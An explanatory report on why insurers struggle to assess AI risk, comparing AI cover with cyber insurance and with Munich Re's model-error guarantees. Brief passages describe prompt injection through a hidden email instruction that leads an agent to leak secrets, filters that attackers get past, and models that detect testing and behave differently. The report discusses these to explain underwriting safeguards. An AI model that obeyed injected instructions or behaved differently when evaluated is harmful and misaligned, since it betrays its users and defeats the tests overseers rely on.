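# The expertise gap between insurers and frontier AI developers

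## What an underwriter needs to know about an AI system

Insurance against losses caused by artificial intelligence is a small and recent business. It covers events such as a customer-service program misleading a buyer or a coding assistant deleting a company's database. To price a policy, the insurer must judge how likely the system is to fail and how much the failure would cost. Most of the people who can judge this are employed by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), or by a handful of organizations that test models. The expertise gap is the difference between what those people know and what insurers know.

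An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Central to the job is estimating the expected loss, which is frequency (how often a loss happens) multiplied by severity (how much it costs when it does). If 2% of a thousand firms make a claim in a year and the average claim is £100,000, the insurer should expect to pay £2 million, or £2,000 per firm. The premium is that £2,000 plus expenses, profit and the cost of keeping capital in reserve for a bad year.

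The 2% and the £100,000 normally come from loss data, the records of past incidents and claims. The underwriter adjusts them for the particular customer and then sets conditions, such as a limit on the payout, a list of excluded causes, and a duty to keep certain safeguards running. Conditions can partly make up for missing knowledge, since an insurer that doesn't know how bad a loss might get can still cap its payout and leave the customer to bear the rest.

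An underwriter needs to know more than averages. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable. Three of them are that someone can assess the risk's probability and severity, that the largest possible loss is limited, and that policyholders' losses are roughly independent of one another. House fires mostly meet the last condition, but AI failures may not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

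### When the customer knows more than the insurer

Suppose that half of the thousand firms are careful, with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and half are careless, with a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges every firm the average expected loss, £2,000 a year. The careful firms expect to lose only £1,000 a year, so some will decide the cover is a poor bargain and drop it. The claim rate among the remaining firms then rises towards 3%, the insurer raises its price, and more careful firms leave. Economists call this adverse selection, and it leaves the insurer that knows least about its customers with the riskiest ones.

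An insurer's AI customers can differ greatly in ways that are hard to see from outside. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several frontier models of similar age and ability. The results varied greatly, apparently because some developers had built better safeguards. An insurer that charged all those developers the same price for cover against copyright claims would undercharge the ones with weaker safeguards.

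The evidence that adverse selection is already happening is weaker. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research body, reports a poll of 600 people who decide or influence insurance purchases at businesses using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). Firms that used it more often, or that had already suffered a severe failure, were more interested in buying cover. The study treats this as a hint of adverse selection, and it may be no more than that. Adverse selection requires a difference in risk that the insurer cannot see. Heavy users have more to insure, but an insurer can ask about usage and charge for it.

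### Why past losses are a poor guide

The loss record for generative AI is short because the technology reached the general public only in late 2022. Some AI-related losses are also recorded under other categories. When a lawyer relies on a citation invented by AI and a client sues, the insurer may record the claim as professional negligence, with no mention of AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human supervision) is in "silent" coverage, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. An insurer learns little about AI from claims under these policies unless someone goes back and identifies which ones involved it.

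Time and better record-keeping would fix both defects, and Jia and colleagues expect enough losses for estimating frequency in the medium term. A harder problem is that the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, which would mean eightfold growth during a one-year policy. In that time the customer may also swap the model, give the agent new tools or let it act without approval, so the system that fails may not be the one the underwriter priced. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to the Geneva Association study, finds it difficult even to say when to underwrite.

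Frequency and severity may also be moving in opposite directions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that insures AI agents and employs *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, built one index of publicly known AI incidents and another of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Over about the same time, the worst cases became more serious, from an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits by 2025. If both trends are real, a price based on 2023 claims would overstate how often today's systems fail and understate the cost of each failure. However, according to the analysis itself, the incident data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

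An underwriter in this position has to examine the system as it is now and the people running it. Who is buying the policy makes a good deal of difference to what the underwriter can examine.

### Three kinds of customer

The most numerous customers are deployers, businesses such as banks, hospital groups and law firms that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to their customers. Much of what an underwriter needs to know about them is organisational, such as whether the agent deals with the public or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, who checks it, and how often they overrule it. The same agent with the same safeguards can be a modest risk when it summarises documents inside a law firm and a serious one when it executes trades for a brokerage.

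Trout and colleagues put special weight on who is in charge of AI risk at the deployer and whether that person can explain the safeguards in use. An underwriter can ask about the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three permissions: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to send messages out or make important changes. An agent with all three can pick up a malicious instruction hidden in an email, look up a secret and send it to the attacker. An underwriter without technical training can learn to ask about this, but checking the answer takes more expertise. A committee of the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for firms that underwrite at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, has published example questions for underwriters who cover lawyers, accountants and architects, Actuarial Post reported. Such questionnaires rely on the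 customer to answer honestly and competently.

A second group of customers builds products on models that other companies have trained. Examples include Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Their insurer needs to know which model the product uses, what the company has added to it, which systems and data the product is allowed to access, and whether the company can go back to an earlier version if an update causes problems. It also needs test results for the finished product, because a badly built product can fail even when the model is sound. These tests, called evaluations, include trials on ordinary tasks and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail.

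An underwriter also needs a way to tell whose fault a failure was. Model providers usually disclaim liability in their contracts, Jia and colleagues note, which leaves the liability with the business that serves the end customer. That business's insurer may in turn want to exclude losses that begin in the underlying model, because they could hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues favour such exclusions for now, but admit that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model made something up or the company had configured it badly. If an insurer writes the exclusion without first making sure that the logs exist, the dispute over fault is only postponed until there is a claim.

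Frontier developers are the hardest to insure. They are few, so an insurer cannot spread the risk over a large pool of similar customers, and a single loss could be enormous. The insurer would also need a different kind of information: what the model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it, whether its safeguards would hold, and whether it might pursue aims that its developer never intended. The answers lie in the model's internals, in training records and in what the developer's staff know. A developer may also keep its most dangerous model from most outsiders, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Mythos Preview. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that.

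An underwriter needs to ask about the companies that supply its customer as well as the customer itself. A hospital's insurer, for example, is exposed to faults in the AI product the hospital bought and in the model that product runs on, whether or not the insurer has asked about either.

### Staff, access and method

An insurer can fall short of this knowledge in three ways, and the remedies differ.

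An insurer may lack staff who can evaluate an AI system. If a customer submits a red-teaming report with a high pass rate, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the testers tried hard attacks or easy ones. Jia and colleagues list the shortage of skills and tools for validating AI systems as an obstacle to insuring them. Insurers must also compete with their own customers for qualified people. In the Geneva Association poll, 36.5% of businesses named a lack of qualified professionals as a difficulty in adopting generative AI. Insurers' own use of AI may not have given them much relevant experience either. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026), an earlier survey of chief risk officers and chief actuaries found the use of AI in the Lloyd's market "still in its infancy".

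Even an insurer that hires an excellent tester may lack access to the system. The developer might let the tester send questions to the model and read the replies, as any paying user can (black-box access), but withhold the internals, the training records and the engineers who could explain an odd result. The depth of the test depends on what the developer, as the insurer's customer, allows. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters offer meaningfully lower premiums in exchange for openness, while granting that openness requires the customer to give up some security and staff time. It is doubtful that a discount would persuade a frontier developer, given what it has to protect.

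Even an insurer with good staff and access to the developer may lack a method for estimating claims from test results. If an agent gives a wrong answer in three of a hundred test conversations, the number of claims in a year will depend on how closely the test resembles real use, how many of the errors anyone notices, how many of those cost money, and whether the agent changes during the year. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Estimating claims is easier for a system that does one measurable job, such as flagging suspicious payments. Asaka thinks it is extremely hard to anticipate all the incidents that could occur with a general-purpose model, which will respond to almost any request. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful and would use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in setting prices, but they consider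 standard benchmarks more useful for sorting applicants than for setting any one applicant's price.

Insurers can, at least in principle, pay to fix a lack of staff, and a customer can fix a lack of access by giving permission. Neither money nor permission fixes a lack of method, because the developer's own experts face it too. Insurers and developers have tried or proposed quite different arrangements for closing the gap. The nine cases that follow can be compared by which of these three shortages each relieves.

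### How much underwriters think they know

Two surveys bear on how well underwriters judge their customers. The Lloyd's Market Association sent its members 31 questions in April 2025 and collected 144 responses over the following months, 94% of them from underwriters. It announced the results in January 2026 in *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*. Respondents picked from 65 real or imagined ways AI might cause a loss and judged how well policyholders were managing each risk they picked. In 45% of responses, they said existing procedures were adequate to bring the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37%, they said only that the procedures were adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18% they called them inadequate.

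Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers the policyholders' side, drawing on an August and September 2025 survey of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, all at companies already using AI daily. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Trout and colleagues see a warning in the fact that nearly half of the underwriters are satisfied while only one business in five has mature governance for its agents. They concede that underwriters may have picked better-than-average customers, but doubt that this explains the whole difference. The lead author's employer sells the remedy, so the comparison deserves a close look. It is suggestive but no more than that, because the two surveys asked about different things. The Lloyd's respondents were asked about AI in a very broad sense, including self-driving cars, and about particular kinds of loss. Deloitte asked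 only about agents, and just 23% of its companies were using them even moderately, so many of those without mature governance had little to govern yet. An accountancy firm could manage its tax software well and have no policy on agents. Both figures are also self-reported opinion.

In the Lloyd's survey's scenario of faulty professional advice, 89% of respondents thought policyholders' procedures adequate, yet 33% did not know whether adequate testing was taking place. Some must therefore have approved of the procedures without knowing about the testing. The exact percentages are weak evidence, since no scenario drew more than 19 responses and the figures for the cyber scenario appear to come from eight people. But many respondents also told the association that the questions were hard to answer, for reasons that don't depend on the percentages: insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI",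 they collect little information about it when they underwrite, and they have almost no claims to learn from.

The customer may not know much more than the insurer about its own AI systems. One AI leader interviewed by Deloitte had discovered that the company kept no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. A company without that inventory could not fill in an insurer's form accurately, even if it wanted to. The textbook account of adverse selection assumes instead that the customer knows its own risk and doesn't disclose it.

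## Cyber insurance: a market that grew before its technical knowledge

Insurers have faced a similar expertise gap before. They have sold cover against computer attacks and failures for about three decades, and for much of that time they knew little about their customers' security. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the period into an experimental phase, one centred on data breaches and one centred on ransomware (malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays).

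At first, insurers knew of few cyber losses they could learn from. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that American organisations had no duty to report most kinds of attack and usually kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Breaches of personal data were the exception, because state laws made companies disclose them, and most early cyber policies covered little else.

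Selling cover anyway made commercial sense. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the usual way into a new market. Insurers offer small, restricted policies, do little modelling in advance and wait for claims. Some may also charge too little, to win customers and collect claims data faster than their rivals. This works if payouts are small and next year's losses resemble this year's, but cyber losses kept changing because attackers changed their methods.

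### What a questionnaire misses

Cyber insurers judged an applicant's security from a long form that the applicant filled in, and many still do. Schwarcz and Wolff criticize these forms because they often miss how a company has set up safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. This safeguard requires a second proof of identity, like a code on a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

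Suppose a company answers "yes" when an insurance application asks whether it uses multi-factor authentication. Its staff may need a code to read their email but not to use the remote-access system, which an attacker would try first. The company may also have exempted an old administrator account years ago and forgotten about it. The answer is true, but the underwriter still doesn't know whether an attacker with a stolen password could get in. A company can also truthfully say that it keeps backups even if they sit on the network that ransomware would lock and nobody has ever tried to restore a file from them. The only way to find out whether these protections work is to try the login or run the restoration.

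More detailed questions help only up to a point because, as Trout and colleagues note, policyholders often answer incorrectly, whether by mistake or on purpose. Even correct answers describe the company on only one day of the year.

Insurers also couldn't easily learn from their claims which answers on the forms mattered, and therefore which safeguards were worth requiring. They would have had to compare the safeguards of companies that were attacked with those of companies that weren't. Schwarcz and Wolff report that claims files often lack reliable information on which safeguards were running at the time. One reason is that the lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want the findings written down, in case they turn up in a lawsuit.

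Insurers could not measure each customer's risk, so they set most premiums by revenue or sector. A company that spent heavily on security therefore got little reduction in its premium.

### Ransomware and the turn to required controls

In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums. Insurers have also come to agree on controls they require before selling a policy. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder.

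Multi-factor authentication was not new in 2020, but insurers hadn't insisted on it sooner. Trout and colleagues attribute the delay to competition. In a "soft" market, when insurers have plenty of capital and compete for customers, an underwriter who demands a new control risks losing the customer to one who doesn't. After heavy losses, cover becomes scarce and customers accept conditions they would have refused before. Trout and colleagues think an agreed minimum standard could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware claims.

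Trout's earlier paper instead explains the surge as a side effect of the Covid-19 pandemic that hardly anyone foresaw. Trout's evidence is that loss ratios (claims as a percentage of premiums) later returned to their pre-pandemic level. But if the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't fully explain it. Insurers had also raised their prices by the time loss ratios fell, and higher prices lower the ratio whatever caused the claims.

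### Scans, cloud data and pooled claims

Cyber insurers have since found ways to check a customer's systems without relying on the customer's word. Trout and colleagues describe automated "outside-in" scans, which examine the internet-facing parts of a company's network and rate its security in minutes. These scans can reveal an exposed login page or outdated server software, but not who has administrator rights or whether the backups work.

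Some of that inside view comes from cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage. A provider already knows much about how its customers have configured their security, and some insurers now partner with providers to use this information. Trout and colleagues credit these methods with making it practical to insure more small and medium-sized firms. Insurers still manually assess large companies with complicated systems.

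Some insurers also stay involved after selling a policy and, according to the Geneva Association, may bundle cover with monitoring, alerts and security recommendations. Specialists such as Beazley and Corvus (part of the insurer Travelers) have built their business around such services. Trout writes as if continuous scanning were now normal practice, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that many insurers still use questionnaires to avoid upsetting their clients.

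Pricing has also become somewhat less crude. Trout and colleagues report that insurers routinely take up to 25% off the premium for a customer with excellent security. But Trout puts a typical cyber premium at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, or $5,000 to $50,000 a year for $10 million of cover. The largest discount would then save the customer $12,500 a year, which would not pay for much security work.

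A group of major insurers set up CyberAcuView in 2021 to deal with the shortage of data. Members contribute their data and receive an analysis of the combined pool. A larger pool gives a better estimate of how often a given kind of attack happens and what it costs. But underwriters can't use it to judge whether a particular applicant's safeguards work, and they can learn which safeguards prevent losses only if the claims files recorded which ones were in place.

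### Whether better assessment reduced claims

The main figures on insurers' results come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state insurance regulators, which publishes data on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups. Trout and colleagues used this data to compare the 25% of insurers with the lowest loss ratios with the 25% with the highest. Those with the lowest averaged 29%, well below the overall market. The gap between the two sets of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection of customers, required controls and security advice led to fewer and smaller claims.

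The figures don't show that, because they sort insurers by the result they are supposed to explain. The best quarter would beat the market even if the results were pure luck. The wider gap also proves little: if every insurer's loss ratio had risen by 40% in 2020, a gap of 53 points would have become one of 74 with no difference in skill. An insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges high premiums. The evidence would be stronger if the insurers with the best technical services beat the market year after year. Trout and colleagues do say that the loss ratios reported for Beazley and Corvus fit the pattern, but two successful firms are little evidence.

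They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which the cyber losses of insured firms grew by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy grew by 250%. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns losses, not profits. But the firms that buy cyber insurance, and that insurers accept, may have been better protected from the start. Insurance could also make ransomware worse, because criminals may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay. Cyber insurers know more about their customers than they did in 2015, but nobody has shown how much that knowledge has reduced claims.

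### The argument of Schwarcz and Wolff

Schwarcz and Wolff drew a pessimistic lesson for AI from this history in an academic paper in August 2025 and a shorter article the next month, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. They were responding to the idea that governments should make AI companies more liable for harm so that insurers, who would then be paying for it, would push the companies towards safety.

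Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be at least as hard to assess as computer networks, and probably harder. The possible failures range from a chatbot that alerts nobody about a suicidal user to an agent that sends money to the wrong place. An assessor would have to work out which failures matter for a given customer and then examine the code and components behind each one. Many incidents will also go unnoticed or unreported. If a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write an attack on it, the victim and its insurer may never know that AI played a part. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may become frequent enough for insurers to model.

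These assessments need technical experts, whom most insurers are unlikely to employ. An insurer could pay a technology firm to do the work, as some cyber insurers did, but Schwarcz and Wolff think competition will discourage this. A thorough assessment takes up the customer's time and gives outsiders access to its systems, and the customer's broker can go to another insurer with a shorter form. An insurer that pays for experts therefore has higher costs and may also lose customers. If this is right, insurers may continue to lack experts even if they could afford to hire them, and some will lack access to customers' systems because they fear losing customers if they ask for it.

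Without a good measure of each customer's risk, insurers will base premiums on revenue and sector, and a careful company will pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Insurers also cannot easily make up for this by demanding safeguards, because there is little agreement on which AI safeguards work. They may find it easier to reduce the customer's legal exposure, such as by bringing in lawyers early so that an investigation's findings stay out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that for many AI systems insurance will do more to limit liability than to prevent harm, and they prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

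The point about competition is strong for slow, intrusive assessments and weaker for quick ones. An outside-in scan requires almost no effort from the customer, so an insurer under pressure to keep assessments light has good reason to use it. Whether the argument holds for AI depends a good deal on whether anyone can develop a useful AI assessment that requires as little effort from the customer.

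### Trout's reply

Trout concedes much of this. He calls the difficulty of pricing individual AI companies undeniable and notes that nearly all the relevant expertise sits inside the industry, which is one reason he wants developers to own an insurer jointly. But he thinks insurance can reduce harm even if its prices stay crude. (He now works for AIUC, which has an interest in the answer, although he finished the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it.)

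Trout points out that insurers can refuse to sell a policy until the customer adopts better practices. A cyber insurer can require multi-factor authentication without knowing how much it lowers the expected loss, as long as the insurer is confident that the control is worth having. An AI insurer could likewise require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read.

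This addresses pricing well but safeguards only partly. As with a "yes" on a questionnaire, someone still has to check that a defence required by the contract works. The insurer can wait until there is a claim to check, then refuse to pay if the customer broke the condition. That threat may keep some customers honest, but it doesn't help a customer that wrongly believed its defence was working.

Trout also distinguishes how carefully a company acts from how much it does. A premium based only on the number of conversations an AI agent handles does nothing to encourage care, because it stays the same when the company installs a better safeguard. But it does give the company a reason to drop uses that are barely worthwhile, because doubling the agent's use doubles the premium. Trout thinks this matters for frontier developers, because competition probably leads them to release products faster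 and more widely than is good for society. The premium has this effect only if it tracks use, however, and revenue is a loose measure of use. Trout and colleagues point out that one firm may occasionally summarise documents with AI while another runs fleets of customer-service agents. They would like insurers to charge by measured usage, with data from the companies that supply the models.

A developer has little reason to worry about catastrophic damage beyond what it could pay, since bankruptcy caps its loss. An insurance premium makes it pay for some of that possible damage now, and even a rough estimate of the risk gives a premium above zero. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge frontier developers around 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to offer none much beyond $500 million. A developer with $300 million of cover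 would then pay $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout thinks the major developers could afford the premiums even for $2 billion of cover. If so, the premiums would probably not slow them down much unless the cost rose steeply with each new release. The scheme also needs a law requiring developers to buy cover from outside insurers, because the largest developers could otherwise insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

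Trout cites cyber insurance as evidence that crude prices can be good enough. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4%, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Outside the ransomware surge, the business has been profitable. Trout grants that these totals are weak evidence of whether insurers price individual customers correctly, and that some of the profit comes from excluding or capping catastrophic losses. Insurers have profited from a risk they understood poorly partly by leaving most of the losses with customers. Among businesses with cyber insurance, it covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite.

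### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with cyber insurance is strongest on how insurers behave. AI insurers will face the same competitive pressure to ask customers few questions, and customers will have the same reasons to keep failures quiet. AI insurers could also face many claims at once, because businesses rely on a few model providers much as they rely on a few cloud providers.

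The technologies themselves match less closely. Both sides of the argument accept that AI losses will involve fewer deliberate attacks than cyber losses do, because a chatbot can give wrong advice without anyone attacking it. That should make the pattern of losses somewhat steadier, although frequent model changes make it less steady. Trout adds, correctly, that an insurer can test a live AI system cheaply, which was never possible with a nuclear power plant. Cyber defenses could also be tested, since companies could hire people to try to break into their networks, but most insurers still relied on forms.

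AI has no obvious counterpart to multi-factor authentication, which does one job on almost any network and has stayed useful for years. Defences against prompt injection vary far more. Trout and colleagues contrast CaMeL, a design that gives firm guarantees by keeping an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, with filters that a creative attacker can get past. Either would satisfy a policy that required only "protection against prompt injection". An underwriter would have to understand the difference to write the condition properly, so writing conditions takes more expertise for AI insurance than it did for cyber insurance.

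Pooling data may be easier for AI than for cyber. Trout and colleagues argue that a record of how often a model makes things up is less sensitive than a record of security breaches, since it neither helps attackers nor exposes anyone's personal details. They add that AI data goes out of date within months, so an insurer gains less by keeping it private. But pooled data goes out of date just as fast. A company may also prefer to hide its error rate from anyone who might sue it. The same problem kept information about safeguards out of cyber claims files.

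Mainstream insurers may not learn about AI the way they learned about cyber, which was slowly and expensively, from claims on policies they had chosen to sell. Many are trying to exclude AI from their policies, and an insurer that does so will have few AI claims to learn from. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. That figure counts requests rather than changed policies, and specialists can still sell AI cover separately.

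Insurers could copy their partnerships with cloud providers when they cover AI deployers, but not when they cover frontier developers. A deployer's model supplier could tell the insurer which version the deployer uses, how heavily, and whether it has switched off the safety filters. Trout and colleagues hope for such arrangements. A frontier developer has no outside supplier with equivalent information, so the insurer has to ask the developer itself.

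## Hartford Steam Boiler and Munich Re: engineers on the insurer's own staff

Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), which opened in Connecticut in 1866, employed inspectors who examined a boiler before the company agreed to insure it. Most cyber insurers, by contrast, sold cover first and learned about their customers' systems afterwards. HSB now belongs to Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that has sold cover for AI errors since 2018 and employs its own specialists to assess AI models.

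### What the boiler inspectors could see

By the middle of the nineteenth century, American factories and ships used thousands of boilers, which often exploded. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* puts the rate in the 1850s at almost one explosion every four days. In 1865, boilers exploded aboard the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamer, and more than 1,800 people died. Few people understood why boilers failed, and most dismissed the explosions as acts of God.

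Some of HSB's founders belonged to a discussion group, the Polytechnic Club, which came up with the idea of selling inspection and insurance together. HSB says the insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. The insurer would have to pay for an explosion, so it had good reason to inspect carefully. British firms had combined the two slightly earlier. According to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, an association of steam users in Manchester at first inspected boilers without covering any losses, and a company founded in 1859 was the first to add a policy.

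HSB reported in 1869, in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, that it would not insure a boiler until its owner had put it in good repair. Its inspectors also looked inside boilers. In a letter that appeared in 1871 in Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, one inspector described a boiler with sediment eight inches deep at the back, so hard that it took a hammer and chisel to remove. Sediment like this keeps water away from the metal, which then overheats and weakens. The engineer in charge objected to another examination and said he had cleaned the boiler three days before, so an insurer that relied on a questionnaire would have recorded it as clean.

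It is less clear how many explosions the inspectors prevented. HSB reported in 1869 that one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had suffered slight damage that month, which would be about 0.5% a year if every month were the same. This can't usefully be compared with the explosion rate for the 1850s, which leaves out minor damage and doesn't come with the number of boilers in use. HSB's customers were also unusual. Some had repaired their boilers to get the insurance, which is a benefit of inspection, but owners of the worst boilers may never have applied. HSB says that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing and maintaining boilers, which would mean that its engineers made uninsured boilers safer too. But this is the company's own account, and boilers might have improved without HSB.

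Still, the method was sensible for boilers. A boiler is a physical object, so an inspector could measure the metal and locate defects. HSB could insist on full access, since a mill owner who wanted cover had no secret design to protect. Engineers learned the main causes of failure, such as corrosion, sediment and faulty safety valves, and those causes left visible signs. Boilers also changed slowly, so one that passed an inspection was probably still sound two months later.

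An AI model lacks the first of these advantages, and often the others too. Munich Re has looked for customers whose models resemble boilers in that their owners allow inspections, they do one job with errors that can be counted, and they don't change much from month to month.

### Who assesses the models, and what they ask for

Banham (2022) writes in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* that Munich Re launched its AI cover, aiSure, at the end of 2018 and found few buyers. The company formed a dedicated team in 2021, after business had picked up. The first policy covered a fraud-detection model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

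The team's main skill is statistics. Jascha Prosiegel, the underwriter who led its North American business in 2023, is an actuary, and other members are research scientists who publish on how to estimate a model's error rate. Even with these specialists on staff, Munich Re gets some of its expertise from outside. Its *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, an interview with the team's head, Michael von Gablenz, names Oxford and Stanford among its research partners. For a separate service that validated companies' AI systems, Munich Re used Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, as its technical partner. Estimating error rates is different work from finding out what a frontier model could help a determined criminal do, and nothing Munich Re has published about aiSure suggests that the team investigates this.

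*Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), written for actuaries, describes the two parts of an assessment. The team first examines how the customer built the model: the business problem, the data, the training, and the arrangements for monitoring and updating it. It checks, for example, whether the training data resembled the cases the model will handle in use. It then reviews records of the model's performance, including stress tests and how the results varied over time and between subsets of the data. A fraud model that is 99% accurate overall may be much less accurate for new customers, which the average would hide.

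The team uses these records to estimate how likely the model is to fall below the agreed level, and by how much. A model that performs consistently well gets a lower premium. Michael Berger of Munich Re said in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that the method works for "any black box model" but requires the customer's co-operation and transparency. The team doesn't need to understand how the model reaches its answers, but it does need trustworthy records of those answers, and the customer holds the records.

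Many aiSure customers are small AI companies whose own buyers don't yet trust their product. A thorough examination by a large insurer helps them sell, so it is part of what they are paying for. This gives them an unusual reason to grant the extensive access that Schwarcz and Wolff expect would drive customers to competing insurers. The incentive would be much weaker for a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which doesn't need Munich Re's name to win customers.

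### Estimating errors without knowing the right answers

Some of the team's statistical work is public. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024), by Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues from Stanford, Munich Re and HSB, examines how to estimate the probability that a model that sorts inputs into categories will put an input in the wrong one.

A classifier usually attaches a confidence to each answer, but classifiers are often overconfident, so an insurer that took an average confidence of 98% to mean a 2% error rate would charge too little. The assessor can correct for this through calibration, which means checking how often the model was right at each level of confidence on examples with known answers that the developer did not use in training. If answers given with 98% confidence were right only 90% of the time, the assessor treats 98% as 90%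 from then on. Averaging the corrected figures over a new batch of inputs gives an expected error rate for that batch without waiting for the right answers, which may take months to arrive.

Ghandwani and colleagues also tried their own method, which reverses a technique called conformal prediction. Conformal prediction starts from a chosen reliability, say 95%, and returns a list of answers long enough to contain the right one at least 95% of the time. The reversed version starts from the model's single answer and estimates how reliable a list containing only that answer would be. They report that the estimates were accurate and erred on the side of caution.

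Von Gablenz says that with this approach Munich Re can "statistically bound" the failure probability of such models, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports. Earlier work had proved that a similar method never underestimates the risk for models that predict a number, but Ghandwani and colleagues say it is unclear whether any such guarantee holds for classifiers. Their experiments split each of five collections of labelled images at random into calibration and test sets, so the two sets resembled each other by design. The method makes no assumption about what the data look like, except that future data will look like past data, and the experiments could not test that assumption.

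### What triggers a payment

The basic aiSure product is a performance guarantee, which pays when a model's measured error exceeds an agreed level. In an example from Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI*, a vendor promises that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If it catches fewer, Munich Re covers the customer's losses.

Suppose a bank faces 10,000 attempted frauds in a year, averaging $200 each, and the model misses 160 of them. The guarantee allows for 100 misses. If the policy pays only for the other 60, the bank receives $12,000. If it pays for every miss once the total exceeds 100, the bank receives $32,000. Prosiegel describes the product as insuring "the risk of errors above expectation", which suggests the smaller sum, while the white paper refers only to the losses incurred, so an actual contract would have to specify which misses are covered.

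Munich Re sets different payout triggers for different uses of AI. In one of its examples, a bank replaces human property valuers with its own model, and Munich Re pays when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. FUGU, which screens online purchases for fraud, offers shops a guarantee on the transactions it accepts, and Munich Re backs that guarantee. A version for mortgage lenders covers "excess" defaults by borrowers whom the model misjudged but not defaults from a general downturn, according to a summary of a Financial Times report in Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. This last trigger looks hard to apply, because many borrowers who default in a recession were good risks when they took out the loan, and somebody has to decide which defaults resulted from the model's errors.

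When the trigger is a simple count, however, there is less to argue about. The customer doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent, and the insurer can use the same measurement to price the policy and settle the claim. But the measurement may leave out something important, such as the size of each loss. If a fraud model caught 99.5% of frauds, comfortably above the guaranteed rate, but missed one worth $5 million, a guarantee based on the number of frauds would pay nothing.

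### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the insurer tests the model on 3,000 cases picked at random from the kind it will handle, and the model gets every one right. The failure rate might be zero, or the tests might have missed rare failures by chance. If the true rate were 0.1%, the model's chance of getting all 3,000 right would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this bound, a shortcut called the rule of three.

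If the bank uses the model a million times a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures, even though the insurer has never seen one. At $200 each, they would cost $200,000. The true cost could also be close to nothing, and the insurer can't tell from the tests which is right. It would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the upper bound to 100 failures a year, and 300,000 to lower it to ten.

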